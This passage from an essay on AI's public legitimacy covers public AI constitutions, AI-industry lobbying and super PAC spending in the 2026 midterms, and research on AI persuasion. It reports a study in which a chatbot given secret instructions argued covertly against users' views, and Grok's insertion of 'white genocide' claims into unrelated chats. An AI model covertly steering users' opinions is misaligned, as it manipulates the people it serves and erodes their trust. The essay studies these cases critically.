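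In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) accepts that publishing Claude's principles helps, because people can then read and criticize them. But publication does not make the principles the rules of any political community, so Abiri's objection to Meta's Oversight Board applies to them too.

Abiri proposes that each jurisdiction write its own AI constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Every frontier model operating there would have to be trained on this constitution, whether a company or a government runs the model. Special AI courts would decide what the principles mean in particular cases, and their decisions would become further training examples.

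This would correct the main weakness of the company exercises, because a developer could not discard a principle it disliked. The courts could also settle conflicts between principles in public, where people could criticize their reasons. In Anthropic's experiment, Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model. For example, one of the public's principles favors a response that goes along with the conversation "without filter," while another favors the one least likely to cause harm.

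Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and says it depends on two unproven premises: that AI will transform power relationships, and that training on a constitution does what its developers claim. The second is more doubtful, at least on the evidence of Anthropic's exercise, in which the company could not measure how closely the model followed its principles. A law requiring developers to train models on a public document would achieve little if nobody could tell whether the models followed it, so regulators would also need to test the models' behavior.

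A public constitution would also give governments influence over what AI models say. In a country with free elections and independent courts, people could challenge a bad principle. Elsewhere, a ruling party could stage a few hearings and present its censorship rules as the will of the people. Even in a democracy, the drafters would have to deal with the disagreements that Anthropic's scoring removed, such as whether the common good comes before individual liberty.

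Such a law would let a country keep out any model not trained on its constitution, which is more power than any company has offered the public. But the constitution itself would mainly govern how a model behaves, so the translator in Lisbon could help write Portugal's, see every model follow it, and still lose work to one of them.

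## How AI companies campaign for acceptance

OpenAI spent $1 million on ten grants for experiments in democratic rule-making. Before the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and a few of their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The companies have also hired lobbyists, bought advertisements, and given money and free products to schools and nonprofits.

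### Lobbyists, advertisements and gifts

Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, reported that 6,110 lobbyists worked on AI that year, up from 1,672 in 2022. Some of them work for general business groups, such as the US Chamber of Commerce, rather than AI developers. Lobbying may win over legislators without changing what voters think, much as Monsanto gained support among British officials while losing it among shoppers.

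The AI industry uses advertising to reach voters. In October 2025, a new nonprofit, Build American AI, prepared a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal instead of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The law does not require the group to name its donors. AI companies also advertised at the Super Bowl in February 2026. Kim (2026), writing in the newsletter Tech Brew, saw those commercials and the political spending as one effort combining "reputational gloss and political influence."

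Gifts from AI companies are harder to judge. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic put $23 million into an AI training academy run by the American Federation of Teachers, a large union. OpenAI later made a version of ChatGPT free for American schoolteachers until June 2027 and started a $50 million fund for nonprofits. A teacher who has used a chatbot for a year can judge it better than one who has only read about it. But the teacher is also a future customer, and a nonprofit that hopes for a second grant has a reason to keep quiet, as does a sports club that depends on a wind developer's money. The gifts have not won general approval, since the country's two largest school districts still announced bans on student use.

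### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and a promise to back AI-friendly politicians in both parties. A rival network, Public First, followed within months.

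| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
| Known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic ($20 million, to a related nonprofit); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
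| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

The donor figures come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) and the public radio station WYSU (2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). This condition has limited force, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigning.

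Estimates of the total depend on what they include. In *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of the industry, counted more than $237 million raised by 17 groups as of mid-June. AI super PACs spent much less on congressional races, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, Sataua reported.

### What the advertisements said

Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate who went on to win the nomination. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and praised support for technology investment to "defeat China," but did not mention artificial intelligence.

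In New York, Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Some of the network's ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration authorities use. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir.

These ads may be effective politics, but they can't earn a social license for AI. A Texan who voted for Gober because of the ad approved of a Trump conservative and may have no opinion on whether states should regulate chatbots. The ads are better understood as a way to win the gratitude of a future member of Congress. Monsanto, by contrast, advertised its own crops under its own name.

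### What the money won

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and Sledge found that $21.3 million of it went on Bores alone. Sataua gives a slightly higher figure for that race, which was the most expensive House primary of the year. Some of the main contests went as follows:

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
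| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), including money from Building the Future, a pro-data center group | | Graham lost, 46.7 to 51.1 percent |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | | Flint conceded |
| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

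Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one critic out of Congress without showing that voters disagreed with the criticism. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

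The networks then became cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." In South Carolina, the money itself became an issue when Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline." Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, attacked AI money and won a race for the state senate.

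*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future finished the election cycle with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Even a high win rate for Leading the Future would not have shown public approval. The group copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Much of Leading the Future's general election money also went to safe seats, so its victories there are weak evidence of its influence and even weaker evidence of public approval.

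Its defeats are ambiguous too. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's fight against regulation, while Landymore (2026), in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*, describes insiders who deny that voters rejected the technology. The insiders' view is plausible for the candidate races. Most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races, which suggests that party mattered more than AI. The local ballot measures are much harder to dismiss, because those voters were voting on data centers, and almost every result went against the industry.

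### Whether opinion moved

Opposition to data centers rose during the campaign spending. Annenberg measured the increase between spring and summer 2026, a period that included the New York primary. Expectations of AI itself hardly changed over the same period.

These polls can't show what effect the campaigns had, because they have no comparison group of similar people who saw no ads. Opposition might have risen further without the campaigns, or the spending might have helped cause the rise by giving opponents something to attack. A company could test this by running its ads in randomly chosen towns and surveying people there and elsewhere. Even if approval rose where the ads ran, the company would learn only that they worked. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on persuasion by AI has the same gap, because it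 measures whether people change their minds and not whether they regard the method as legitimate.

### A product that can argue

Unlike Monsanto, a seed company that had to buy newspaper space to make its case, AI companies sell a product that can change people's minds, and hundreds of millions of people talk to it every week.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

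| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity.

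The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered less than quantity, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made false claims. Five to ten months later, the AI models' influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' influence had disappeared.

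Participants in that experiment had agreed to discuss a policy. People who open a chatbot to plan a trip have not, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they divided the participants at random into three groups:

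- For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A second group used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

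Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a slight effect.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people about basic income, which came up in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40 percent of participants never encountered the subject. The mentions were also short. Timing explains part of the gap between the covert and open effects, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. But even among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within the previous day, the covert effect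 was less than a third as large as the open one.

Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, though they trusted and used it about as much as the other users did theirs. A company that argued harder through its chatbot would risk losing customers. In May 2025, people quickly noticed when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

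In both studies, researchers told the models what to argue, and the subjects were public policies and a charity, so neither shows a company using its model to promote itself. The results suggest that a company would probably gain little by having its chatbot insert praise for AI into unrelated answers, such as recipes. But someone who asks a chatbot whether a data center will raise their electricity bill has already brought up the subject, so a slanted answer wouldn't require an awkward change of topic. Its effect might be closer to that of the open conversation, though neither experiment tested this.

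### Who supplies the facts

The third of the eight indicators is that information comes from independent sources. Advertising isn't expected to meet it, and ads don't undermine consent if people can also get the facts elsewhere. But AI industry money reaches many of those other sources. A voter who distrusts Leading the Future may turn to Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic. A teacher may learn about AI at an academy that three AI companies pay for. A resident who asks a chatbot to explain a developer's noise study is relying on an AI company that may need the data center.

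The information may still be correct. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, and a chatbot may explain the noise study better than anyone the town could afford to hire. But a chatbot is not an independent source, because its maker can change its answers at any time. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain power by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

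### The right to campaign, and what disclosure would add

AI companies may argue their case, and American law protects their political spending. They know things about AI that legislators need to know, and a badly written state law can do real damage. Their critics campaign too. Anthropic said it made its donation because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast resources flowed to groups that oppose regulation. In the most expensive race, the side that wanted stronger safeguards outspent its opponents.

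Campaign Legal Center, which wants to end unlimited election spending, argues that this money drowns out ordinary people. The ballot measures suggest that it did not do so on data centers. The argument is more convincing for issues that never reach a ballot. Two networks funded largely by AI companies and investors argued over how strictly to regulate the industry, but truck drivers who want slower automation had no comparable network.

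A rule that each ad must name its largest donors and their industry would at least let voters see who is behind the ad and discount it. A viewer who sees the name "American Mission" on an ad can't tell that it has anything to do with AI. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big had each sent over 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware corporations, which had registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint accuses the groups of concealing which companies made their ads.

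Labels may not weaken a message. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinion by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels. A label that names a funder might work differently because it reveals a motive, but readers still couldn't tell from it whether the message was true.

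Companies could publish the instructions they give their chatbots, but that would not be enough, because training can also make a model favor one side. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders regularly ask chatbots the same questions and watch for answers that become more political. An auditor could ask several companies' models every month whether a town should accept a data center, and publish the replies next to what independent engineers say.
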